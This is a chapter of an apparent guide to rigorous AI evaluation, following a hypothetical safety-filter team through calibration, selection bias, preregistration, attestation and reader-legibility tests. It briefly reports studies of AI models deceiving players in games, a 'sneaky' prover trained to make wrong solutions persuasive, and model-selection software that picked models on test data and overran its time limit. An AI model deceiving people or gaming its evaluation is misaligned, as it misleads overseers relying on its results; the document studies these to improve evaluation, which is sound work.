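More elaborate scorers are not necessarily better. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) uses purpose-built games to test whether AI models will deceive or betray other players, and compares a generic judge with bespoke ones written for each game. One reviewer labelled 59 cases, two of which were excluded because of faulty set-ups. The generic judge agreed with the reviewer on 49 of the remaining 57 (86%) and the bespoke judges on 44 (77%). Gu and colleagues adopted the cheaper generic judge, which is reasonable because the bespoke ones showed no advantage. But a difference of five cases does not show that the generic judge is more accurate. It is also unclear whether either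 is as reliable as a person, because a second reviewer labelled only 20 of the cases. The two reviewers agreed on 17 of them, which is compatible with a true rate of agreement anywhere from 64% to 95%.

### Adjusting the filter and measuring its calibration

The team can now adjust the filter. If it wants to treat the scores as probabilities, it also needs to measure how far they are from the truth. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The team sorts the requests into bins by score and calculates

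ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of requests in bin *b* and N is the total. For this filter, confidence_b is the average score in the bin, and accuracy_b is the share of its requests that really are harmful. On the 80 development requests, the team finds:

| Scores | Requests | Average score | Share harmful | Gap | Gap × n_b/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 40 | 0.15 | 2/40 = 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
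| 0.6 to 0.8 | 8 | 0.70 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Above 0.8 | 32 | 0.95 | 32/32 = 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.020 |

The ECE is 0.075, so the scores are off by 7.5 percentage points on average. With the threshold at 0.6, the filter catches 38 of the 40 harmful requests (95%) and flags 2 of the 40 harmless ones. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the weights stop a bin with very few cases from counting as much as a bin with many. It also suggests looking at the largest gap, here 0.10, when a big error in any bin would be serious.

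The ECE depends on how the team bins the scores. If the team put all 80 requests into one bin, the average score would be 0.525 and half the requests would be harmful, giving an ECE of only 0.025. The scores in the lowest bin are too high and the others are too low, so the errors partly cancel out. Very small bins inflate the ECE instead. If eight requests all score 0.75 and the filter is perfectly calibrated, the share that turns out to be harmful will still differ from 0.75 by about 12 points on average, by chance. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that this kind of bias becomes negligible only when there are few bins relative to the number of cases. The team should therefore choose its bins before looking at the scores, or set them by a fixed rule, as *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) did.

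A filter can also separate harmful requests from harmless ones well while giving unreliable probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found this with Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two existing safety filters that were among the most accurate it tested. It also counted how often each filter was wrong with more than 90% confidence, because ECE is an average and can hide such errors. Such errors matter for the team's filter because a harmful request that scores 0.02 will get through at any threshold the team is likely to use.

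### Why the team cannot announce its best score

After a few days the team will have several versions of the filter and will want to report the one with the highest score. That score will usually be too high even if nobody has made a mistake. Suppose the team has ten equally good versions that each catch 80% of harmful requests in the long run, and tests each one on its own 100 requests. Each score has a standard error of

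√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, so the best of the ten scores should be about

80% + 1.54 × 4 points ≈ 86%

On new requests, the winner would catch 80% on average. The inflation grows with the number of versions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the corresponding multipliers as 1.03 for four draws and 1.77 for 16, which would put the best score at about 84% and 87%, respectively.

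In practice the team would test all ten versions on the same requests, which reduces the inflation. An unusually easy set of requests raises every version's score, so it doesn't give any one version an advantage. If the scores correlate at 0.75, the part that differs between versions has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the expected best score falls to about 83%.

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured this effect in their own software, which tries many statistical models on a dataset and picks one. The software had picked the model using the test data, then reported that model's score on the same data. This inflated its reported accuracy by at most 0.27 points, about a fifth of what a formula for independent scores predicted. The software had also overrun its time limit, which gave it more computing time than its two rivals. When Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults,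 the share of datasets on which the software won fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. Picking models using the test data accounted for 4.8 points of that fall, and unequal computing time accounted for most of the rest.

Public leaderboards have the same problem. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, when its leaderboard listed 173 systems. They estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to the 79.2% scored by the two joint leaders. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Keeping the tasks secret would not remove this inflation, because it comes from chance rather than leaked answers, but testing the winner on other tasks reveals it. When Xu and colleagues picked leaders using half of the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks and rescored them on the other half, the leaders' original scores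 were off by an average of 2.4 points.

The filter team's inflation could be larger, since the team keeps adjusting the filter to the same few requests. Hu and Tang had AI models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a rewrite only if it scored better on a small set of cases. Final scores on that set were 13 to 20 points higher than on unseen cases when the set had 16 cases, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Those experiments used small models and other tasks, so the numbers do not transfer directly to the filter, but the team's 80 development requests are closer to 16 than to 256.

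The team logs every version it tries, including abandoned ones, with the date, the settings, the reason for the change and the scores. In the simulations in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), reporting the best score on the same data used to select it added 1.5 points with three candidates and 4.0 points with 50. A reader who does not know how many versions the team tried cannot tell which figure is closer to the inflation in the team's own score.

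The team also needs to write a stopping rule before it starts. If it carries on until it likes the score, it will tend to stop after a lucky one. Suppose the rule is to stop after six versions or ten working days, whichever comes first, and to choose the version that catches the most harmful validation requests while flagging no more than three of the 60 harmless ones. The chosen version catches 54 of the 60 harmful requests (90%). Even with this rule, 90% slightly overstates how well the version performs, because it is the best of up to six scores on those requests.

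### Freezing the system and the plan

The team freezes the system version, the scoring method and the pass mark before the confirming test begins. For the filter, this covers the model and its instructions, the threshold, the scoring script, the version of any model judge, and rules for problems such as a request that times out. The team can identify each file by its hash, a short string calculated from the contents that changes if even one character is altered. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer questions from conflicting information, recorded the system, data, scorer and hypotheses in a file with their hashes before each external test, then ran the test once.

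A hash shows that a file has not changed since someone recorded the hash, but not when they recorded it. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) acknowledges this limit, as it recorded the time of its freeze only in a private repository. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) relied instead on the time when its plan reached a public website, because researchers can forge the dates on their own files. The filter team could send its hash to someone outside the company without revealing the plan, because nobody can work out a file's contents from its hash.

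The plan should also set out what the team will do if the filter fails. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) fixed three pass marks in advance and committed to reporting a failure as the finding if nothing met them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, adds that evaluators should record the result they expect, check the items and scoring code before the run, and register which departures from the plan they will allow.

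Some departures are unavoidable, so the team keeps a numbered log of them. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) lists every use of its test data after the freeze and discloses that one test ran before the freeze. Two clauses of the study's plan conflicted over whether this was allowed, and the researchers set the test's numerical criterion after running it. Because they disclosed this, readers can discount that result and still rely on the others. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, the researchers discovered after one test that a scoring rule had been too lenient, and they stopped using those numbers as evidence.

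Someone also has to look after the sealed set. The engineer who collected the requests can keep them and run the frozen filter on a separate machine. Outsiders who test a company's model over the internet have more trouble keeping their questions secret, because the company receives every question they send. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that some developers offer not to retain the data, but evaluators may be unable to verify that they don't. This is why the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully private one.

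Developers can avoid storing a secret test set. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) publishes a program that generates new test cases from a secret random number, so anyone can inspect how it makes the cases without learning what they will be. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its methods in March 2026 and then applied them to six models released afterwards. The researchers could not have chosen their methods to suit those models' results, although registering first would not stop a developer from training on published test data.

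### Opening the sealed set

The frozen filter flags four of the 100 harmless sealed requests, which is within its limit, but it catches 84 of the 100 harmful ones, short of the pass mark of 92. The 95% Wilson interval for that catch rate, a standard range for a proportion, runs from about 76% to 90%. The same formula would give 84% to 99% for the 38 of 40 harmful requests caught in development. That range would be misleading because it accounts for chance in which requests the team got, but not for the team having chosen the threshold to suit those requests. Some of the drop from 95% to 84% may still be chance, as 40 requests is a small sample.

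The team now has to report that the filter failed. It can read the 16 missed requests and improve the filter, but the sealed requests then become development cases, and the next attempt will need new sealed requests. Repeated attempts also give a bad filter more chances to pass. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a bad filter, the chance that at least one of two independent tests does so is almost 10%. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) deals with this by setting an overall error budget in advance and counting every test against it, including abandoned ones. With a 5% budget split evenly between two planned attempts, for example, each attempt could have at most a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing a bad filter.

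The Wilson interval also assumes that the 100 requests are independent. If the engineer had written 20 requests and reworded each one five times, the test would contain much less information than 100 independent requests. Kwon's study shows how much this can matter. Several code-review systems each reviewed eight files three times, for 24 runs per system, and every file contained a planted defect. A system that looked at the code twice found the defect in 22 runs, and one that looked once found it in 14. Treating the 24 runs as independent gave a *p*-value of 0.017 for the difference, which many researchers would report as statistically significant.

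But repeated runs on the same file mostly had the same outcome. In 21 of the 32 combinations of file and system, the system found the defect either all three times or never. When Kwon treated the eight files as the units of evidence, the *p*-value rose to 0.0625. The *p*-value for another comparison, with an outside tool, rose from 0.019 to 0.109. Kwon concluded that the study had not established any difference between the systems, and that a better study would need 12 to 25 files, not more runs on the same eight.

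The study's title is only partly accurate in saying that Kwon fixed the scorer first. A second AI model checked a sample of the scorer's verdicts after most of the scoring was over. For the outside tool, Kwon sealed the final marking rules about four minutes after scoring had begun, and nobody can recover the earlier versions. Kwon discloses both facts and does not claim to have fixed the rules for that tool in advance.

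### Which claim each check supports

By now the filter team has an ECE, a measure of how well the scorer works, and three catch rates. A high figure for one of these can easily pass for evidence about another. Möller (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, guards against this by stating the limits of every check. Möller's system used AI models to pick out passages on 56,198 web pages that specialists ought to review, and the study lists four checks:

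| Check | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Every page has a recorded status | The system covered all 56,198 pages | It reviewed every page equally closely |
| All 35,998 flagged passages went through basic evidence checks | Each has a recorded evidence status | The flagged problems are real |
| A model reread 300 pages that the system had given low priority | Some low-priority pages may still need review | How many such pages there are overall |
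| Two models judged the same 182 cases | How consistent the models are | Whether either is right |

In the last check, the two models agreed on 75.8% of cases. They would have agreed on 48.4% by chance, given how often each used each label. Möller therefore also reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

(0.758 − 0.484) / (1 − 0.484) ≈ 0.53

On this scale, 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

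In the check on low-priority pages, the model found a possible problem on 100 of the 300 pages. This does not show that the system had overlooked problems on a third of all low-priority pages, because Möller deliberately chose pages that were more likely to have problems and no person checked the model's verdicts. The study is a developer's account of its own system, parts of which are secret, but readers can see which conclusions Möller thinks the evidence supports.

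### What attestation can prove

Hashes and logs are of limited use to a reader who suspects that the company tested one model and reported on another. Hardware attestation addresses this suspicion by using a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the machine's owner cannot read or alter. A chip in the computer signs a statement of exactly which software is running in that environment.

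Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a working version in *Attestable Audits*. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the auditor the encrypted test. The environment runs the test and publishes the score with a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the data. Neither side sees the other's secrets. Customers can later get a similar statement showing that the model answering them is the one that was tested, which guards against a company swapping versions. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement that lets evaluators use private questions without showing them to the developer.

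Running a small, compressed model cost Schnabl and colleagues $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with $0.12 for a less compressed version on an ordinary graphics processor. They expected newer hardware to reduce the cost to about five times normal. Users also have to trust the company that makes the secure hardware. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that neither Google's nor Amazon's main service for running AI models offered customers this kind of attestation, although both companies sold some of the underlying technology.

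Even perfect attestation would leave most of the filter team's problems unsolved. It could prove that a particular version of the filter caught 84 of 100 requests in a particular file, but not that the labels were right or that the requests resembled what customers would send. A company could also run ten attested tests and publish only the best one, unless it had to make every run public. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which concerns public bodies that use AI to assess grant applications, suggests a partial remedy. The agency would publish the hashes of the approved model, marking guide and instructions in advance, so that it could not later change what counts as the correct set-up. People would still have to judge whether the marking guide was sound.

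### Signs that a sprint has gone wrong

Readers can find many faults by comparing the plan, the log and the announcement. The following should prompt questions:

- The team lowered the pass mark, removed cases or narrowed the definition of harm after seeing the sealed results. If the filter team announced that 80 out of 100 was enough after all, the test would no longer count as confirmation.
- The announcement gives a development or validation score without saying so, or gives the best score without the number of versions tried.
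- The log has gaps, such as a jump from version 2 to version 5, or mentions a sealed test that the announcement leaves out.
- The sealed score is as high as the development score after weeks of tuning. This can happen by luck or with a large development set, but someone should check whether sealed requests leaked.
- Nobody tested the scorer on known-bad cases.
- The results combine runs made under different conditions. Zhang and Zhao found that merging two sets of result files raised their software's win rate from 57.1% to 61.2%. The software had hardly changed between the runs, but its rivals had done worse on a busier machine.

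Some of these have innocent explanations. A team that finds a real bug in its scoring script after opening the sealed set should fix it, publish the scores from before and after the fix, and confirm the corrected result on new requests.

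## Testing whether people who did not build the system can follow the evidence

The filter team now has a frozen filter, a failed test and a folder that holds its plan, log, requests, labels and results. A legibility evaluation checks whether outsiders can use that folder without the team's help. It differs from the sprint in almost every respect:

| | Calibration sprint | Legibility evaluation |
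|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To adjust the filter and its threshold | To find out whether outsiders can follow, check and reproduce the evidence |
| People | The creator team | People who had no part in the build |
| Data | Requests the team uses for tuning and choosing versions | The frozen filter and its record, with an error planted in some copies |
| Permitted changes | Anything, until the freeze | None while the test is running |
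| Output | An adjusted filter and its scores on known cases | Task results, times, verdicts and a list of readers' questions |
| Claim it allows | "The chosen version caught 54 of 60 harmful validation requests" | "19 of 20 outside readers reproduced the sealed score without help" |

The sealed test comes between the two. Its score of 84, against a pass mark of 92, is the main result in the folder, and the legibility evaluation tests whether readers can find it and draw the right conclusion.

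### Recruiting readers and setting the pass mark

The readers should resemble the people who will rely on the evidence, such as a customer's security staff or a manager who has to approve the filter. The team that built the filter, the engineer who collected the requests and the people who labelled them can't take part, because they already know what is in the folder. Similarly, according to RegDesk's summary of US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance, a medical device manufacturer's employees should not be subjects in usability tests they are responsible for. The guidance also treats professionals and untrained users as separate groups because they make different mistakes. The filter team would likewise report results for engineers and managers separately.

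Each reader gets the frozen filter and its record, and nobody from the team gives a demonstration or explains how the folder is organised. Someone outside the team runs the sessions, because an engineer might mention in passing which file holds the final results, and the test would then no longer measure whether readers can follow the record without help. A reader who gets stuck can send the team a written question. The organiser logs the question and answer, and the task counts as completed with help. The questions also show where the record needs work. If seven readers ask which threshold applied during the sealed test, the team knows to put it on the first page.

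The team can first try the folder on a few people and rewrite whatever confuses them. It then needs new readers for the real test, because people who have already seen the answers would make the revised folder look clearer than it is. The FDA's guidance on medical devices similarly separates formative evaluations, done while a design can still change, from final validation testing.

The closest precedent for the pass mark is the FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), which advises companies on testing whether shoppers understand the label on a medicine. It recommends setting a target for each essential message before the study, and counting the target as met only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above it. Suppose the filter team recruits 20 readers and sets a target that at least 70% of people like them can complete a task unaided.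 Then at least 19 of the 20 must succeed, since the Wilson interval for 18 of 20 starts just below 70%. A target of 85% would require more than 20 readers, because even a perfect score from 20 gives an interval that starts at 84%.

### Five tasks for the readers

The tasks follow the steps that a careful outsider would take before relying on the filter:

| Task | What the reader does | What counts as success |
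|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Writes it in their own words | Includes the version, the kind of request, the limit of 15 misses in 100 and the 95% confidence |
| Find its evidence | Points to the result that tests the claim | Picks the sealed score of 84 out of 100 |
| Reproduce one result | Runs the frozen filter on the sealed requests | Gets 84 |
| Find a planted error | Checks the reported figures against the individual results | Identifies the altered figure and corrects it |
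| Reach a verdict on safety | Decides whether the evidence supports the safety claim | Concludes that it does not, because 84 is below the pass mark |

A reader can copy out the claim without understanding it, so the organiser should also ask how it applies. The FDA guidance gives the example of asking how many teaspoons of a medicine to give a child of a certain age and weight. For the filter, the organiser could ask whether the claim covers a request written in Spanish, which it doesn't. A reader who guesses has an even chance of getting a yes-or-no question right, so the guidance recommends checking such answers with an open question, such as asking the reader to explain.

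A hurried reader may pick the wrong catch rate because the folder also contains the higher rates from the development and validation requests.

Reproducing the 84 can mean recounting the team's saved outputs or running the filter again. A recount catches mistakes in arithmetic, while a rerun also reveals missing files or settings, or a different version of the filter. The organiser should decide in advance which the task requires, and how close the reader's count must be to 84 if the filter's scores vary slightly between runs.

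For the planted error, the engineer who kept the sealed requests could change the reported number of false alarms from four to two and leave the individual results unchanged. This wouldn't affect the verdict, since both numbers are within the limit of five. Some readers should get an unaltered copy, because a reader who objects to every figure will find any planted error. Readers should know that some copies contain errors but not whether theirs does. The result applies only to the kind of error planted, since people who notice a wrong total may still overlook a label that contradicts the company's policy.

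In the last task, the reader says whether the evidence supports the claim, does not support it, or the record is too unclear to tell, and gives reasons. Someone who rejects the claim because the filter flagged four harmless requests has reached the right answer for the wrong reason. The organiser should ask about the written claim rather than whether the filter is "safe", because the folder contains no evidence about disguised requests or other languages.

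### Measuring success and agreement

For each task, the organiser reports how many readers succeeded unaided, how many succeeded with help and how long they took. The organiser counts readers who give up as failures and excludes their times, because someone who quits after ten seconds would otherwise make the record look quick to use. The organiser should also report false alarms alongside the number of planted errors found. If eight of ten readers find the altered figure, but seven of the ten with clean copies also report an error there, most of the first group may have been guessing.

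Agreement between reviewers shows whether different people draw the same conclusions from the same material. Suppose two reviewers use the company's written policy to judge 200 of the filter's decisions, and each calls 40 of them (20%) unsafe:

| | Reviewer B: unsafe | Reviewer B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: unsafe | 25 | 15 |
| Reviewer A: safe | 15 | 145 |

They agree on 170 of the 200 decisions, or 85%. But two people who each picked 20% of the decisions at random would also agree often, mainly because both would call most decisions safe. The agreement expected by chance is

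0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68

Cohen's kappa, which Möller used in the study of health insurance websites, is then

*κ* = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

The reviewers reached only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. In the table, at least one reviewer called 55 decisions unsafe, but both did so for only 25 of them. The two models in Möller's study had the same kappa as the reviewers despite agreeing less often, because chance accounted for less of their agreement.

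When unsafe decisions are rare, two reviewers can agree on most decisions without agreeing on which ones are unsafe. If each reviewer called only four of the 200 decisions unsafe, and they chose different ones, they would agree 96% of the time but have a kappa slightly below zero. The organiser should therefore report the full table as well as kappa.

Reviewers can agree much more closely than a kappa of 0.53. For *Evaluation Cards*, two reviewers independently sorted 730 recommendations about AI evaluation into categories, and their kappas ranged from 0.865 to 0.895 depending on what they were classifying. But even a kappa of 1 would not show that reviewers are right. Estimating kappa also requires many cases, so when 20 readers each give one verdict on one claim, the organiser should instead report how many chose each answer.

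### Why ease ratings are not enough

Asking people whether a record was easy to use is no substitute for watching them try to use it. At BNP Paribas, a French bank, managers approve AI systems based on tests that engineers run. In one review, someone asked which tests produced a model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI. Answering required searching a 209-line log for ten responses. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that the bank and Dalhousie University built to make such results easier to follow, and a study of whether people could use it.

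Ten people answered six questions about a finished evaluation using its raw files, then six matching questions using the dashboard. They got 27 of 60 answers right with the files and 42 of 60 with the dashboard (*p* = 0.016). The typical time per question fell from 56 to 30 seconds. The study's abstract attributes this drop to the dashboard, but the evidence for it is weaker (*p* = 0.064).

The dashboard helped most when it already more or less showed the answer. Only one in ten participants could count the requirements in each score band from the raw files, while nine in ten could do so from the dashboard, which sorts requirements into bands. Participants did better with the files when counting the tests in the evaluation, with seven correct answers compared with three from the dashboard, which groups tests by requirement and so makes individual tests harder to count. A folder with a good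 summary therefore still needs a full list of results that is easy to find.

Participants also tried to start a new evaluation by themselves. Nine people reached this task, and five launched a run at the first attempt. Two of the others gave up within seconds, one ran out of time and one submitted the address of the wrong page. With so few participants, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is wide, from about 27% to 81%. The average rating for how easy it was to launch a run alone was 4.11 out of 5, so anyone who looked only at the ratings would have seen no sign of a problem.

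It also matters that the dashboard's builders wrote the questions, collected the answers through the dashboard and analysed the results. They excluded themselves as participants, but everyone they tested worked at the same bank. Nine of the ten people who finished were AI researchers, although the builders had designed the dashboard for staff in compliance and risk management. The tenth did no better with the dashboard than without it, but gave up on seven of the 12 questions, so that result is weak evidence about non-technical readers.

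Several features of the design could have favoured the dashboard. Everyone used the raw files first, which gave them practice before the dashboard phase, and links in that phase opened a view that already showed the relevant item. Eight of the ten people got the same set of questions for the raw files, so that set may have been harder. Quériaux and colleagues disclose all of this and describe their result as a difference in reading performance, not as the effect of the interface alone. The disappointing launch result is more credible than the favourable ones, because bias towards their own product would probably have raised the success rate.

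### What a published record leaves out

Reproducing a result is a stricter test of a record than answering questions about it. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* attempted this with Laya Typed-Decisions, a small AI model that answers questions about office work, such as whether to pay an invoice. The developer, Convai Innovations, had published its results in a model card, a document that describes a model and its performance. Gowthamkumar Nandakishore, who declares no ties to the company, ran the released model on the same 400 cases, each with five questions:

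| Measure | Model card | Reproduction | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.766 | 0.767 | Yes |
| Expected calibration error | 0.213 | 0.214 | Yes |
| Brier score | 0.062 | 0.066 | Closely |
| Average error on rating questions | 0.242 | 0.242 | Yes |
| Soft accuracy | 0.471 | 0.509 | No |

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the reference probabilities, so lower is better. Soft accuracy multiplies the model's probability for each answer by the reference probability and adds up the results. The reproduction's 95% interval for soft accuracy ran from 0.499 to 0.520, so chance variation in which cases were tested is unlikely to explain the gap.

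Nandakishore tried to find the cause. Running the model on a different processor with more precise arithmetic gave 0.509 again, as did versions 0.3.3 and 0.3.20 of the developer's software. The search ended there because Nandakishore could not determine from the card which exact software versions produced the published score. The developer may have used different evaluation code or different data. The card also came without the model's individual answers, so nobody could check which ones differed. Nandakishore published all 2,000 answers from the reproduction, which would let the developer make that comparison.

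Even the figures that could be reproduced took some investigation. Brier scores for these questions are commonly calculated in two ways, and the card did not specify which it used. Nandakishore's plan had assumed the wrong one, which gives about 0.37 for this model, six times the published figure. The developer's code, which the card linked to, showed the correct version. A reader with only the card could have taken the difference for a serious failure to reproduce and accused the developer of a false claim.

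The reproduction also corrected the card's impression of the model's confidence. The card warned users not to treat the confidence scores as calibrated, and its comparisons suggested that the model was overconfident. The model was actually underconfident, with an average confidence of 55% and an accuracy of 77%. Expected calibration error does not distinguish between the two because it ignores the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a company accepted the model's confident decisions and passed the rest to staff, an overconfident model would let mistakes through, whereas this one would send staff many decisions it had got right. With a cut-off of 70% confidence, the uncorrected model would have settled fewer than one in five decisions without staff.

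Nandakishore also trained a new copy of the model using the card's recipe, and the copy reached an accuracy of 0.771. This is good evidence that the published accuracy figure is real. But the reference answers came from another AI model, so the published and reproduced scores both measure agreement with that model rather than correctness. In one known case, that model had missed a duplicate invoice. On 120 new claims about fictional documents, half of them unsupported, Laya was right only 62% of the time. Nandakishore designed these claims and directed the AI agents that carried out the experiments, so the 62% figure is better read as a sign of a possible problem than as a reliable estimate of Laya's accuracy.

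An outsider trying to follow most published results would have to stop much sooner. *Evaluation Cards* collected 101,955 results for 5,816 AI models and checked whether each came with a minimal set of details for rerunning the test. For ordinary tests, those details were only the maximum length of the model's answers and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, test and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one required detail. Results from tests of AI agents never included the plan for the evaluation or the limits on it.

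In 180 cases where a developer and a third party had both reported on the same model and test, the developers' reports contained none of the basic details, while the third parties' reports contained an average of 16.6% of them. Some developers may have published the details in places that the project's data sources did not cover, but a reader who relied on those sources would not have found them. For 98.2% of model-and-test pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers can rarely compare two accounts. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold.

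The project shows these gaps in a technical view and a plain-language view. Where settings are missing, for instance, the plain-language view reads "how this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The developers interviewed 12 people who work with evaluations and got generally positive feedback, but they have not yet done the systematic usability testing they plan. Because ratings and success diverged so far in the bank's study, favourable interviews are weak evidence that readers will reach better verdicts.

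### How a clear record can mislead

Passing a legibility evaluation shows that outsiders can check the evidence, not that the system is safe. If 19 of 20 readers correctly conclude that the filter failed its test, the record has passed the legibility evaluation, but the company still shouldn't deploy the filter. Reproducing a better score also wouldn't show that the test requests resemble what customers write. The FDA guidance similarly notes that data on whether people understand a medicine's label do not predict how they will use the drug.

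A clear record can also persuade readers of something false. An early example is *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024), in which OpenAI researchers trained AI models to write solutions that are easy to check. A large model, the prover, solved school mathematics problems, and a smaller one, the verifier, judged whether the solutions were correct. The researchers rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. They repeated the training over several rounds, each time training the verifier on solutions from earlier provers.

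Kirchner and colleagues also gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the prover was trained only to get correct answers, its solutions became long and hard to understand, and people judged them less accurately. When it was trained with the game, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The finding about the sneaky prover comes from a pilot study that the researchers call potentially flawed. If it holds, the training also made the sneaky prover's wrong solutions more convincing.

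The helpful prover wrote clearer solutions but solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers, a loss that the paper calls a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check. It does not test whether people find the rewritten solutions clearer, leaving that to future work.

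*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues that games of this kind optimise for legible reasoning rather than true conclusions. This is too strong for the helpful prover, whose rewards depended on getting the answer right. But the researchers could reward correct answers only because they had an answer key, and no such key exists for whether a filter is safe to deploy.

The 2024 paper also divides checkability into completeness and soundness, a distinction that is useful for assessing the readers' verdicts. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, including those from provers trying to fool it. A single record can't test readers for both. The filter's evidence doesn't support its claim, so a reader who rejects everything would judge it correctly. The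 organiser could therefore add two mock records, one of a valid test that the filter passed and one with a confident, well-written summary of a faulty test.

Newer studies have measured how explanations affect people's judgement of AI answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people an AI model's answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. Half of the answers were wrong, and the researchers chose questions that participants would struggle to solve themselves. Each group had 25 people, and three of the five groups saw the following:

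| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative. Their results are more favourable than that, since the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by only about four. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a four-point difference could easily be due to chance. Even the 11-point gap between the two kinds of explanation isn't conclusive. The study gives some support to including the case against a claim, but a larger study would need to confirm the benefit.

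The effect also depends on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 people to solve visual puzzles, then showed them an AI model's answer, followed by an explanation. Seeing the answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

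Explanations did help people answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw an AI-written explanation got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer, possibly because readers can check a written argument against a written question more easily than a description of a pattern. But the AI's answers were wrong 40% of the time, and even with explanations, people corrected fewer than half of these errors.

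Explanations may distract people from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants liked the explanations accompanying an AI system's advice. Eye tracking suggested that they read these instead of checking the shift plan, although they did not accept significantly more of the advice. Explanations that send readers back to the evidence may work better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

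The filter team can test its summary the way Cohen and colleagues tested explanations. Each reader would first give a verdict and a confidence rating using only the plan and the results, then read the summary and answer again. If the summary makes readers more confident but no more accurate, the team should rewrite it so each statement points to a result the reader can check, including the 16 requests the filter missed.

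## Choosing evaluators and judging their independence

Suppose the filter team studies the 16 requests its filter missed, builds a new version and wants to test it. Someone has to write new sealed requests, run the new version on them and report the result. The engineer from another department could do this again, but a customer relying on the result might prefer someone whose salary doesn't come from the company.

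### Five questions about an evaluator

An evaluator can be independent of a developer in one respect and dependent on it in another, so readers learn more from several narrow questions than from the label "independent":

| Question | What to look for | The engineer from another department |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns, pays and selects the evaluator? | Shares, fees, donations, free services, and who drew up the shortlist | The company, in every respect |
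| Who chooses the tests? | Who wrote the cases and the scoring rules | The engineer, within the question the creator team set |
| Who controls access, time and publication? | What the evaluator can see, for how long, and who approves the report | The engineer sees everything, but managers set the schedule and decide what leaves the building |
| What other business and personal ties exist? | Consulting, investments, past and future jobs, friendships, family | Colleagues, and perhaps shares in the company |
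| Who can end the arrangement? | Notice periods, and what happens after an unwelcome result | A manager, at any time |

The engineer does well on the choice of tests and on access, and badly on everything else. Those two strengths are enough to stop the creator team from tuning the filter on the sealed requests, but the company can still shelve a bad result.

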